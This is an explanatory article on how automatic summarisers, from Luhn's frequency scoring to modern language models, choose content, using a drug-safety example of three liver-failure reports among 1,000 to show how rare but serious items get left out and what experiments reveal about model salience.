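# How language models choose what to summarise, and how rare but serious cases get left out

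## What a summariser does and what counts as rare

Automatic summarisation uses software to produce a short text that stands in for a longer one, or for a whole collection. Research began in the 1950s, and for about half a century most systems copied out the sentences that scored highest on some formula. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have largely replaced them. These models summarise in new wording, and people now rely on them for summaries of medical consultations, meetings, legal files and much else.

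A summary is shorter than its source, so it must leave some things out. *Content selection* is the choice of what to include. A common worry about language models is that they select what is usual and omit a rare item even when it matters more than everything else in the source.

Suppose a drug-safety officer gives a model 1,000 reports from patients taking a new medicine. Each report names one suspected side effect: 940 name nausea, 57 headache and 3 liver failure. The model writes a one-sentence summary saying that patients mostly reported nausea, with some reports of headache. The summary is accurate, but it omits liver failure, the one finding that could take the medicine off the market. Its *coverage*, the share of the source that a summary represents, is 99.7% if we count reports (997 of 1,000) and two out of three if we count distinct side effects.

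### How the text comes out

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes what a language model does as conditional generation, which means that the model continues whatever text it receives. Software first splits the instruction and the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as one sequence. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(w_i | w_<i), where w_i is the next token and w_<i is everything before it (the instruction, the source and the summary so far). The software draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes again. This repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end.

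A language model can summarise without any extra components. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, another version of the same textbook chapter, describes putting "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read) after an article and letting the model continue the text. Current models have also had further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, so a plain request for a summary works.

In the example, "nausea" is a very probable next word after "Patients mostly reported". After "some reports of headache", a full stop and "and" are both plausible. If the model produces the full stop and then the end marker, the summary omits liver failure. The model can leave it out without ever listing the three findings and removing one. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may well contain such a list, but they generate it one token at a time too.

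A model's internal activations carry information about which words it treats as important, although the person reading the summary has no importance score to look up. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM*, had seven models summarise each document ten times, at lengths from 10 to 100 words. They measured a word's importance to a model as the share of the ten summaries that contained it, then trained small networks to predict those shares from the model's activations as it processed the source. The predictions were more accurate than those from a copy of the model with randomised weights, and they were best in the middle-to-late layers.

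Zhou and colleagues measured what is usually called *salience*, which is how strongly a model tends to keep a piece of information when space is short. Trienes and colleagues measured it similarly in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and checked which questions about the source could be answered from each one. For example, the disease a trial treated is highly salient if it appears in the 10-word summary, while the trial's statistical design is less salient if it first appears in the 100-word summary.

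### When the score was in plain view

In older systems, anyone could read the selection rule in the program. In Luhn's *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), an IBM 704 computer scanned an article, used word frequency and distribution to score the significance of each word and then each sentence, and printed the top sentences as an "auto-abstract". Nenkova and McKeown explain in their survey *Automatic Summarization* (2011) that Luhn set two cut-offs, which excluded words that were too common to indicate a topic and words that were too rare within the document.

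Frequency soon had company. Edmundson, in the 1960s, added a sentence's position, the words it shared with the title and headings, and cue phrases such as "in sum", and found frequency the least useful of the four for the scientific articles in question. By the time of Hahn and Mani's *The Challenges of Automatic Summarization* (2000) the standard design fitted on one line:

Weight(U) = Location(U) + CuePhrase(U) + StatTerm(U) + AddTerm(U)

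U is a unit of text, usually a sentence. StatTerm is the part based on word counts, and AddTerm gives extra weight to words that also occur in the title, the opening paragraph or the user's query.

Nenkova, Vanderwende and McKeown (2006), in *A Compositional Context Sensitive Multi-document Summarizer*, built a system to test how well a summariser can work by counting words alone. A content word's probability is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of content words in the whole input. One version of the system weights each sentence by the mean probability of its content words. The system takes the best sentence, resets the probability of every word in it to 0.0001 so that the next sentence adds something new, and repeats until the summary is long enough.

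This method can be worked through by hand on the 1,000 reports. Treat each report as one sentence whose only content word is the side effect, with "liver failure" as a single word. The probabilities are then 0.94 for nausea, 0.057 for headache and 0.003 for liver failure. Nausea is chosen first and its probability falls to 0.0001, so headache is chosen second and liver failure third. Liver failure therefore appears only if the summary has at least three sentences. SumBasic, a related system that Nenkova and McKeown describe, squares the probability of a used word instead of resetting it. Nausea then goes from 0.94 to 0.88 to 0.78 and takes the first six sentences, and liver failure comes tenth. So even among systems that only count word frequency, a small difference in how they treat repetition decides whether the rare item is included.

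Some of these systems also gave more weight to words that were rare in a large background collection of documents. The TF\*IDF weight multiplies a word's count in the input by log(D/d), where D is the number of documents in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. Suppose nausea occurs in one background document in ten and liver failure in one in 10,000. With base-10 logarithms, 940 mentions of nausea in the input score 940 × 1 = 940, and 3 mentions of liver failure score 3 × 4 = 12. Nausea still scores far higher, even though each mention of liver failure counts four times as much.

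Another family of methods scored sentences by centrality, meaning how much each one resembles the others. Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, treat each strong resemblance between two sentences as a vote. In the simplest version, where all votes are equal and a sentence also votes for itself, a nausea report gets 940 votes and a liver-failure report gets 3. LexRank itself gives more weight to votes from sentences that are themselves central. Without this weighting, sentences in a document on a somewhat different topic could vote one another into the summary, which Erkan and Radev consider obviously unwanted. They are right for a digest of news stories, but in drug safety the document that differs from the rest may be the reason for reading the collection.

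People also favour repeated content when they summarise. Nenkova and colleagues looked at 30 sets of about ten news articles, each with 100-word summaries by four people, and found that 95% of the five most frequent content words in a set appeared in at least one of the four summaries. Words that all four people used occurred 31 times in the input on average, while words that none of them used occurred about twice. When the researchers scored ten people and 16 systems by how closely their summaries followed word frequency, people took the top five places. A person also came last, apparently because this summariser tried to cover every topic, including those mentioned only once. The instructions were to write for the general news pages of the *Washington Post*, and frequency is a sensible guide for that job. For the 1,000 reports, the last-placed summariser's approach would have been the best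 choice.

### When leaving something out is an error

Summaries can be faulty through *fabrication* or *omission*. Fabrication, which the technical literature mostly calls hallucination, means including something untrue or unsupported. Omission means leaving out something in the source that the reader needed. The nausea-and-headache summary contains no fabrication, so a checker that verified each claim would pass it.

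The last four words of that definition of omission matter most, since every summary leaves out most of its source. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post on evaluating generated text, Reiter writes that most such texts summarise their input, and that nobody minds the loss of unimportant data. Including it can even make the text less useful. An omission is an error when the missing content is essential to the text's purpose. Reiter's example is a patient who tells a doctor about feeling hot all the time. If the consultation note leaves out that remark, a wrong diagnosis may follow.

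Whether an omission is an error therefore depends on who is reading and why, and cannot be judged from the source alone. Karen Spärck Jones argued in 1998, in a paper that Nenkova and McKeown discuss, that summarising without regard to purpose and reader was wrong-headed. Hahn and Mani distinguish indicative summaries, which help readers decide whether to open the source, from informative ones, which replace it. Omitting the liver failures does little harm if the safety officer will go through all 1,000 reports anyway, but if everyone reads only the summary, no one will learn about them.

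Hahn and Mani also report that people rarely agree on which sentences or paragraphs a summary should include, so an auditor cannot simply treat one person's selection as the right answer. Liver failure in a safety review makes a good example because its inclusion is not in dispute.

### Rare in what, and how bad

"Rare" can mean at least three things in this setting, and arguments about summarisers often slide between them.

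*Training frequency* is how often a kind of content occurs in the model's training text. *Genre frequency* is the share of documents of one type that contain a given kind of information. Trienes and colleagues, who call it "topic prevalence", found that only 26% of the 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials in their study contained any answer to a question about adverse effects. *Batch frequency* is the share of the documents being summarised that contain a given item, which is 0.3% for liver failure in the example.

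A subject can be common in a model's training data but rare in the batch of reports it is summarising, or the reverse. Medical writing discusses liver damage from drugs at length, so the subject probably appears many times in the training data, yet it occurs in only three of the 1,000 reports, and might occur in just one. A reaction that nobody has described before could appear in 400 of the reports, giving it a training frequency close to zero and a batch frequency of 40%. If a model leaves out the liver cases, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, and training on more medical text is unlikely to help. Unfamiliarity is the first explanation to consider if the model leaves out the new reaction despite how often it appears in the batch.

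*Severity* is how much harm follows if the item is true and nobody acts on it. Drug regulators treat it separately from frequency. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of designated medical events, which are conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. The list has 62 entries, including hepatic failure (liver failure), according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. EMA's *Signal management* page states that reports of these events deserve special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria", so three reports are enough to make someone look.

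Three reports of liver failure are not enough to show that the medicine damages livers. EUPATI, a European patient education programme, warns that the medicine may not have caused the suspected reactions in the European databases, and that the data cannot show how likely a patient is to have one. Working out that likelihood would take other facts, such as how many people use the medicine. So 3 in 1,000 is only the frequency of these cases in the batch, and it cannot establish anyone's risk. The "if" in the definition of severity allows for this uncertainty. A good summary would report three cases of liver failure with the cause not established.

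The summary covers much less when reports are weighted by severity. Suppose each report of nausea or headache has a weight of 1 and each report of liver failure has a weight of 1,000. These weights are arbitrary but not unreasonable. The total is then 940 + 57 + 3,000 = 3,997. The summary accounts for 997 of this, so its coverage falls from 99.7% to about 25%.

### The claim, in three parts

The worry about language models, stated in full, is really three claims. Each could be true without the others.

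One hypothesis is that models favour familiar content, meaning that, other things being equal, they keep what resembles the common patterns in their training data and drop what does not. Keeping other things equal is the hard part. If a model drops three reports out of 1,000, that doesn't show training is the cause, because Luhn's program, which had no training data, would have dropped them too. A proper test has to vary familiarity while holding steady how often the content appears in the batch, its position and its length.

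Another claim is that nobody can inspect the selection. If a frequency counter leaves out liver failure, we can see that it scored 0.003 and that the summary had room for only two sentences. A language model gives no such figure. Someone can still compare the summary with the source, if they have time to read it, or look for the internal signals that Zhou and colleagues found. The claim therefore depends on both which checks are possible and whether a busy office will do them.

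The last part is that decisions suffer. This happens only if the reader relies on the summary, the missing item would have changed the decision, and no other source, such as a colleague or a second database, supplied it in time. This part does not depend on the first, because a safety officer who never hears of the three liver failures is no better off if batch frequency turns out to have caused the omission.

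## How training could make a model favour familiar content

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on instructions paired with example responses, including summaries. In *preference tuning*, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. Familiar content could gain an advantage at any stage. Researchers have measured several of the effects involved, mostly in question answering and story writing, but the claim that these effects influence what a summary keeps is still largely inference.

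### How much weight familiar content deserves

To judge whether a model favours familiar content too much, we need some idea of how much weight that content should get. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, proposed a formula. It treats the source and the reader's background knowledge as two collections of small units of information. For each unit, d is its share of the source and k is its share of the background knowledge. The unit's ideal weight in the summary is

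weight = (1/C) × d^α / k^β

where α and β are positive numbers that set how much each share matters, and C scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Peyrard derived this form from a few requirements. If two units are equally common in the source, the less familiar one should weigh more. If they are equally familiar, the one that is more common in the source should weigh more.

The table compares two units with α = 1. It leaves out C, which does not affect the comparison.

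| | d | k | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar unit | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

With β = 1, the unfamiliar unit weighs 20 times as much as the familiar one, although it takes up far less of the source. With β = 0, background knowledge has no effect, and the familiar unit weighs 25 times as much as the unfamiliar one. Peyrard's theory does not allow a negative β, but the last column uses β = −1 to represent the suspected bias, because a negative β gives familiar units more weight. The familiar unit then weighs 12,500 times as much as the unfamiliar one.

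The order of the two units switches at a β of about 0.52. Any lower value, including zero and small positive values, puts the familiar unit first, so a model can leave out the unfamiliar unit without preferring familiar content, just by giving novelty too little weight.

In the 1,000 drug reports, nausea is about 313 times as common as liver failure. If nausea is also 1,000 times as common in the background text, as in the TF\*IDF example, then setting β = 1 gives liver failure about three times the weight of nausea. TF\*IDF gave nausea the greater weight because it uses only the logarithm of background rarity.

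But the formula has no term for severity. A drug-safety officer already knows that medicines can damage the liver, so k may not be small for this reader. Peyrard suggests setting k low for anything related to a reader's query. That would keep the liver failures in the summary, but only if someone asked about them.

Peyrard tested the formula on news summaries for readers who had already seen an earlier set of articles, which served as the background knowledge. The full score had a rank correlation of 0.211 with human ratings of content, compared with 0.192 for a score based on the source alone. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the full score's penalty on repetition.

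### Probable words when the source is in view

During pretraining, the model incurs a penalty of −log P for each token in the text, where P is the probability it gave that token. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Suppose that "nausea" follows a certain phrase 500 times in the training text and "liver failure" follows it once. The average penalty over those 501 cases is lowest when the model gives "nausea" a probability of 500/501 and "liver failure" a probability of 1/501, matching their frequencies in the text.

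Models tend to learn rare content less well than common content. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that seldom occur in training text. It describes *gradient dilution*, in which the expected adjustment to the model from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Common facts adjust the model steadily in one direction, while rare facts adjust it only occasionally, and later training on common material often overwrites their effect. Rare names also tend to split into many tokens, which makes them harder to learn.

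The software that draws each token can widen the gap. A common method called nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities total at least a set threshold, such as 95%, and discards the rest. Suppose the probabilities for the next token are 90% for nausea, 6% for headache and 3% for liver failure. Nausea and headache together exceed 95%, so liver failure has no chance of coming next. It could still appear later in the summary, at a point where it is more probable.

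The probability of each word in a summary also depends on the source. A word that is very rare in training text can become the most probable next word once the prompt contains it. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models copy by matching context. The model finds an earlier place where similar words occurred and predicts whatever came after them. If the summary so far reads "three patients developed", the model can match those words to similar ones in the source and predict "liver failure", even if that phrase rarely followed them in the training text.

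Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce strings that fitted easily into their inputs. In one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then changed some tokens at random. The models were less accurate when more of the repetitions remained intact, probably because many places in the string looked alike. A thousand reports in nearly identical wording might cause similar errors. But a summary does not need to copy its source exactly, and the repetition in this test was in the input, so it is closer to batch frequency than to training frequency.

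An older result suggests that a model can favour probable wording even when the prompt contains everything it needs. In an experiment reported in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 had to restore sentences whose words were in reverse order. Its accuracy was 0.97 when the answer was a probable sentence and 0.53 when it was an improbable one. For turning Pig Latin back into English, the figures were 0.83 and 0.28. GPT-4 is several generations old, however, and restoring a sentence is a different task from choosing what to report.

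The closest thing to a causal test involves a choice between two names in the prompt. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country that had occurred more often in their training text. Later they picked by position in the prompt, and with enough practice sentences they learned to pick the right answer. The researchers then rebalanced the ordinary training text so that every country occurred about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the practice sentences too, which shows that the differences in frequency had caused it.

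The same sequence appeared in OLMo-2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing on some tasks. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often. But the question required them to recall how large each country was, so they may have done worse on rarely mentioned countries because they knew less about them, not because they still preferred famous names.

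*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) expresses the general idea as a formula, multiplying how often an entity occurs in pretraining by how often a given task occurs with that entity. The product acts as a prior, a starting expectation that the evidence in the prompt has to overcome. When the prompt points to one candidate and the prior favours another, the model may choose the wrong one. In a summary, the evidence might point to liver failure while the prior favours nausea. Applying the formula to summaries is conjecture, because a summary can include both.

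### Knowing enough to see that something matters

A model might also omit a rare item because it knows too little to recognise its importance. Models tend to know less about subjects that appear less often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, increased from 25% to above 55% as the number of these documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

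Rare questions might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on questions that had few, which the original model had also answered badly.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a simple linear operation on a model's activations recovered facts of a given kind better when the terms involved were frequent in the training text. This link was strong enough to estimate how often a term occurred in that text without seeing it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the link between a fact's frequency and correct recall appears early in pretraining and grows stronger as training continues.

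These studies test recall, but a summariser does not have to recall text that is already in its prompt. Kandpal and colleagues, who produced the best-known evidence that models struggle with rare facts, also tested models with a 300-word passage containing the answer in the prompt. Questions about rare facts were then no longer harder. Models were somewhat more accurate on them, as people were, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler.

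Unlike a question, a request for a summary usually doesn't specify what the model should look for. If a report includes the term "liver failure", the model can recognise from those words that it is serious. If the report mentions only yellow eyes, dark urine and confusion, the model has to connect those signs to the liver before it can recognise why the report matters. Medical texts often discuss that connection, but the model would be less likely to make a similar connection for a syndrome that few people have written about.

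MIMIC-RD, a study cited by Badhe and colleagues, tested this kind of recognition. Open models failed to identify about 60% of the rare diseases in its cases, even though the prompt contained the relevant signs and symptoms. This is the best evidence that a model's lack of knowledge can matter when it has the source text. However, the study tested diagnosis and did not ask for summaries. A model that cannot name a disease might still report the symptoms, and a doctor reading the summary could then make the diagnosis.

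### Habits learned from example summaries

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, including their choice of content. For example, an older summariser, described in *Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling* (2020), shortened sentences by deleting phrases. To teach it which phrases to delete, researchers compared the text with a human-written summary using ROUGE, a score for overlap in wording. If deleting a phrase raised the score, they treated the phrase as dispensable. Such a system learns to cut whatever the writers of its example summaries usually left out. If those writers seldom mentioned side effects, it would learn to cut even severe ones.

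A modern model could pick up similar habits from news articles and scientific abstracts. Most of the trial abstracts that Trienes and colleagues studied did not cover adverse effects, so a model that imitated these abstracts too closely might omit adverse effects too. But in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the same researchers report that how often a genre covers a topic did not by itself predict whether models kept it. If models did learn from the genre, they learned something subtler than how often it covers each topic.

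A model can pick up a habit from a small number of training examples, at least in fiction. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno investigated why one open model kept producing stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias, and traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. No comparable study has traced an omission in a summary to the training examples that caused it.

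*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how much each stage of training changes a model's writing. The study collected 1,389 very short stories from successive versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and used a model from the other family to measure how surprising each story was per token. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories 9% less surprising for OLMo-2 and 25% less for Zephyr. Preference tuning did not reduce the surprise further by this measure, but the stories kept becoming more familiar when each family's own trained model was used as the reader.

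*Content Reduction, Surprisal and Information Density Estimation for Long Documents* (2023) found that summaries by T5, an earlier neural summariser, were also less surprising than their sources. But plain wording alone could produce that result, because a summary can report a strange event in ordinary words. The drop in surprise therefore does not show that the summaries left strange events out.

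### What raters reward

Preference tuning could favour the familiar even if every example summary were well chosen. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer text that seems familiar and easy to process. They write a rater's score for a response as

score = usefulness + w × log P + noise

where P is the probability that a pretrained model gives to the response, and w is the strength of the bias. If w is above zero, raters give extra credit to typical text.

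To estimate w, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses, each pair answering one prompt and rated equally correct, and checked which response raters found more helpful overall. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 using those from another, both clearly above zero. A response that was fairly typical compared with its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one that was fairly untypical.

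A modest bias in the ratings can have a larger effect on the model. Preference tuning usually includes a penalty, of strength b, for drifting too far from the original model. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that if the ratings bias has strength w and two responses are equally useful, ideal tuning raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + w/b. If w and b are equal, the power is 2. Suppose the original model would write the familiar one of two equally useful summaries nine times out of ten. Tuning then raises the odds in its favour from 9:1 to 81:1, and the other summary's share falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

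Usefulness can outweigh this bias. If raters see that one summary includes the liver failures and value it for that, their ratings push the model towards including such cases. The bias matters most when two summaries look equally good, as they may well to a rater who has not read the 1,000 reports and does not know what is missing. Typicality bias could plausibly affect what a model includes in this way, but the study did not test it.

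The evidence from summaries is weaker than the headline result. Zhang and colleagues also examined a collection in which people had chosen the better of two summaries. Five pretrained models gave the chosen summary the higher probability in 51.6% to 56.4% of 2,500 pairs (chance would give 50%). Sampling error is about two points either way, so the lowest figure could be chance. In three collections of other kinds of response, the range was 56.2% to 61.7%. This comparison also did not match the pairs for quality, so raters may have chosen some of the more probable summaries because they were better. P also measures how typical a whole text is, so a preference for typical text would not necessarily count against a rare event reported in ordinary words, such as "three patients had liver failure".

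Papers disagree about which stage of training makes models' answers so uniform. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of the responses gave the same option, which the paper attributes to training on instructions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference tuning removed it. The disagreement affects how to fix the problem, because better preference data would do little about uniformity that came from the example responses.

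Models now do much of the rating used in training, and they could in principle pass on a preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little evidence that training gives models this preference. They asked models at each stage of training which of two stories was better, and estimated that no trained model's preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as one percentage point. Because they used only ten story prompts, they could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

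### When the unexpected stands out

Training might also teach a model to favour unfamiliar content. Newspapers tend to report unusual events, such as house fires, so a model trained on news summaries could have learned to pick them out. Pretraining would help, since recognising unusual events requires a good sense of what is normal. In Peyrard's formula, such a model would have a positive β.

In *Expect the Unexpected?*, Lin and Zeldes (2026) looked for a link between surprise and importance in 255 English documents, ranging from academic articles to conversations. Each document had five summaries, some by people and some by models. They scored every entity (a person, place or thing) by how many of the summaries mentioned it, and used a small language model to measure how surprising its mentions were in the document. Entities that appeared in at least one summary were slightly more surprising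 than the rest, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Lin and Zeldes conclude that important entities are more surprising. However, when they allowed for the length, position and grammatical structure of each mention, entities that appeared in more summaries were slightly less surprising.

So the study does not firmly support either view. It also could not isolate the effect of training frequency, because the small model had the preceding text as input, and a name becomes less surprising once a document has repeated it a few times.

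## What experiments show about the content models choose

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training data, so many researchers have studied the models' output instead, recording which content models keep when a summary must be short. These experiments can show whether rare content tends to be left out and what is kept in its place, but they seldom explain why a model made those choices.

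### Asking for shorter and shorter summaries

Researchers often measure salience by asking a model to summarise the same text at several lengths. They assume that the model drops the least important content first as the word limit shrinks. Suppose a model summarises the 1,000 drug reports in 10, 50 and 200 words, and liver failure appears only in the 200-word version. A safety officer who asks for 50 words will not learn about the liver failure, even though the model can report it.

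*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* tested 13 models in this way, from small open ones to GPT-4o, with summaries of 10 to 200 words. The texts were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The average abstract had 290 words and the average transcript almost 11,000. The researchers picked slightly unusual tasks, such as summarising an abstract, because training data probably contain few examples of them, which makes it less likely that a model was repeating a selection it had learned.

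To track what survived, the researchers drew up a list of questions for each kind of text. GPT-4o read sample summaries and proposed questions that they answered, such as what the main intervention in a trial was. Software grouped the paraphrases, and the researchers merged groups that overlapped, which left between 10 and 21 questions per kind of text. Another model answered each question from the full document and split its answer into single claims. The score for a question in one summary is then

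score = answer claims found in the summary / all answer claims

If an abstract makes four claims about side effects and the 50-word summary contains one of them, the score is 0.25. The researchers averaged these scores only over documents that contained an answer to the question, so an abstract that doesn't mention side effects does not lower the average. The average measures how much of the information on a topic the summaries keep when the source covers that topic.

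The method depends on models keeping to the length limit. Most wrote somewhat less than the limit allowed, and the newer models came closest to it. The method also assumes that longer summaries repeat the claims in shorter ones and add to them. They mostly did, though less reliably for the weaker models.

### Side effects in a quarter of the abstracts

Models followed a clear order of priority when summarising trials. Even ten-word summaries included what the trial was about and which condition it treated, while study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

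How often a topic appeared in the genre did not explain this order. Trienes and colleagues found that adverse effects and biological markers both kept a steady place in the summaries of abstracts that mentioned them, although only 26% of the trial abstracts covered adverse effects and 40% covered biological markers.

That is evidence against one version of the worry, in which a model learns what trial summaries usually contain and cuts everything else. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would leave out the three liver failures. A topic that occurs in 26% of abstracts is about 87 times as common as an item that occurs in 0.3% of reports. The side effects had also already been judged important enough to include in a 290-word abstract, and a 200-word summary has to cut only about a third of that length.

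GPT-4o was instructed to write questions that most documents of the genre could answer, and it drew them from summaries that models had written. A topic that appeared in only one document, or that every model left out, therefore had almost no chance of becoming a question. The study could measure how well models kept uncommon topics, but it could not detect when they dropped a unique one.

Also, although adverse effects are uncommon in this genre, they are common in medical writing as a whole, so favouring familiar content would not lead a model to drop them.

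### What experts rate highly and what models keep

The researchers then asked 18 experts to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. Three physicians rated the questions about trials, and five people with relevant training rated each of the other sets. The experts' rankings matched the models' only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.24 and a high of 0.35 for the best model, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. A baseline that filled the summary with randomly chosen text scored 0.22.

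Some of this mismatch reflects disagreement among the experts. The astrophysicists' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.16, so the models had hardly any shared standard to meet. The physicians agreed more, at 0.46, while the models' correlation with them averaged 0.25. That gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only three physicians.

The table gives some of the paper's examples, with all scores on a scale from 1 to 5. "Kept" is how fully summaries answered the question, "model rating" is the importance a model gave the question when asked directly, and "expert rating" is the experts' average.

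| Question | Kept | Model rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: results of the treated group against the control group | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: relation to existing theories | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Astrophysics: limitations of the study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

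All three physicians gave the statistical results the top mark, and one thought readers should work out the recommendations themselves. The summaries kept the recommendations but left out much of the statistics. The scoring exaggerates this omission a little, because an answer full of figures contains many claims and a short summary cannot include them all. The physicians also rated topics without writing summaries, and might have chosen differently if they had written them.

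The model ratings come from a separate test of whether models can report their own priorities. The researchers gave each model the same instructions as the experts five times, changing the order of the questions each time. On average, a model's ratings in one run had a correlation of 0.45 with its ratings in another, compared with 0.98 for the order in which its summaries kept content. The correlation between ratings and summaries averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Asking a model what matters in a document is therefore an unreliable way to find out what its summary will contain. Stronger models did better on this test, so newer models' ratings may match their summaries more closely.

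GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the experts' (0.53) than its summaries were (0.25). The model could rate a topic roughly as an expert would and still give it little room in a summary. This weakens the explanation that models omit rare items because they know too little to recognise their importance. Selection in a summary therefore depends on more than the knowledge a model draws on when asked directly.

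When the same model summarised the same trial abstract five times, it chose mostly the same claims each time. Agreement between the summaries was about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it fell somewhat as summaries grew longer. The researchers suspect that each document has some less prominent topics that may or may not be included. If a rare item is one of these, it may appear in one summary and be missing from the next.

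### Word counts and attention heads

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of probe on a much larger scale, with everyday text from 3,000 news articles, 819 messenger chats and 100 French call-centre conversations. Seven models each wrote ten summaries of every text, 274,330 in all. The researchers then compared the words the models kept with those that older methods would choose: the most frequent words, those nearest the beginning, and those ranked highest by TextRank, a centrality method.

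The models' choices resembled one another and differed sharply from those of all three older methods. Human-written summaries fell in between. Repetition alone is therefore a poor description of how models choose, though it may still influence them, and the arithmetic that makes a frequency counter drop liver failure does not directly apply to them. But part of the difference may come from words such as "the", which a raw count ranks highly and the models' importance scores ranked low.

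Names, main actors and central events scored highest. About half of the scores were 0.1, meaning the word appeared in only one of the ten summaries. A large part of any one summary would therefore be missing from summaries of most other lengths.

The same study looked for the source of these choices in the 512 attention heads of a small Llama model. Each head is a component that determines, for each token, how much the model draws on every other token in the text. The researchers added up the attention each word received while the model processed the source, before it wrote anything, and checked whether its summaries later kept the words that received the most. In the chats, 505 of the 512 heads scored at least 0.5 on a measure of agreement between the most attended words and those the summaries kept, where 1 is perfect, and one of the best heads averaged 0.77. The match was weak for news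 articles, which are longer and have more words to rank.

Larger models did not encode importance more clearly than smaller ones. The researchers did not alter any attention heads to see whether the summary changed, so the evidence is correlational. A head's activity could track importance without affecting what the model includes in the summary.

The two studies differ on whether models from the same family select similar content. Zhou and colleagues found that models within a family, such as Llama or Qwen, tended to resemble one another more than models of similar size did, especially on news. Trienes and colleagues found no consistent family resemblance. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues compared words, while Trienes and colleagues compared claims, which is closer to measuring what gets left out. Two models can report the same fact in different words, so a vocabulary shared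 within a family could look like shared selection. Trienes and colleagues also used more technical texts, and Zhou and colleagues had only two families with more than one member. The question matters in practice because a second model can catch the first one's omissions only if the two select differently.

### Outcomes over reasons, and settlements that vanish

In documents longer than abstracts and chats, the part that matters may be a small share of the text. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) studied 1,049 legal opinions in which annotators had marked the sentences stating the issues, reasons and conclusions. These sentences made up under 8% of the opinions but about two-thirds of the text of expert summaries.

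Eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarised the opinions without being told what to look for. The best model covered 72.5% of the important facts on average, against 98.2% for the experts' own summaries, which should score close to 100% on a test of this kind. Depending on the model, the summaries left out 28% to 47% of these facts and got only 3% to 6% wrong. On 40 scientific articles, the best models came close to the human summaries, perhaps because arguments make up most of a scientific article and so are easier to find.

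Conclusions survived best. To compare the three roles, Elaraby and Litman computed a bias score,

bias = (1 − coverage) / log(1 + share)

where coverage is the fraction of a role's facts that the summary contains, and share is the fraction of the document's arguments that have that role. A higher score means worse treatment. In a subset of 100 opinions, all eight models had a higher score for issues than for conclusions, and six had a higher score for reasons than for conclusions. The two smallest models were the exceptions.

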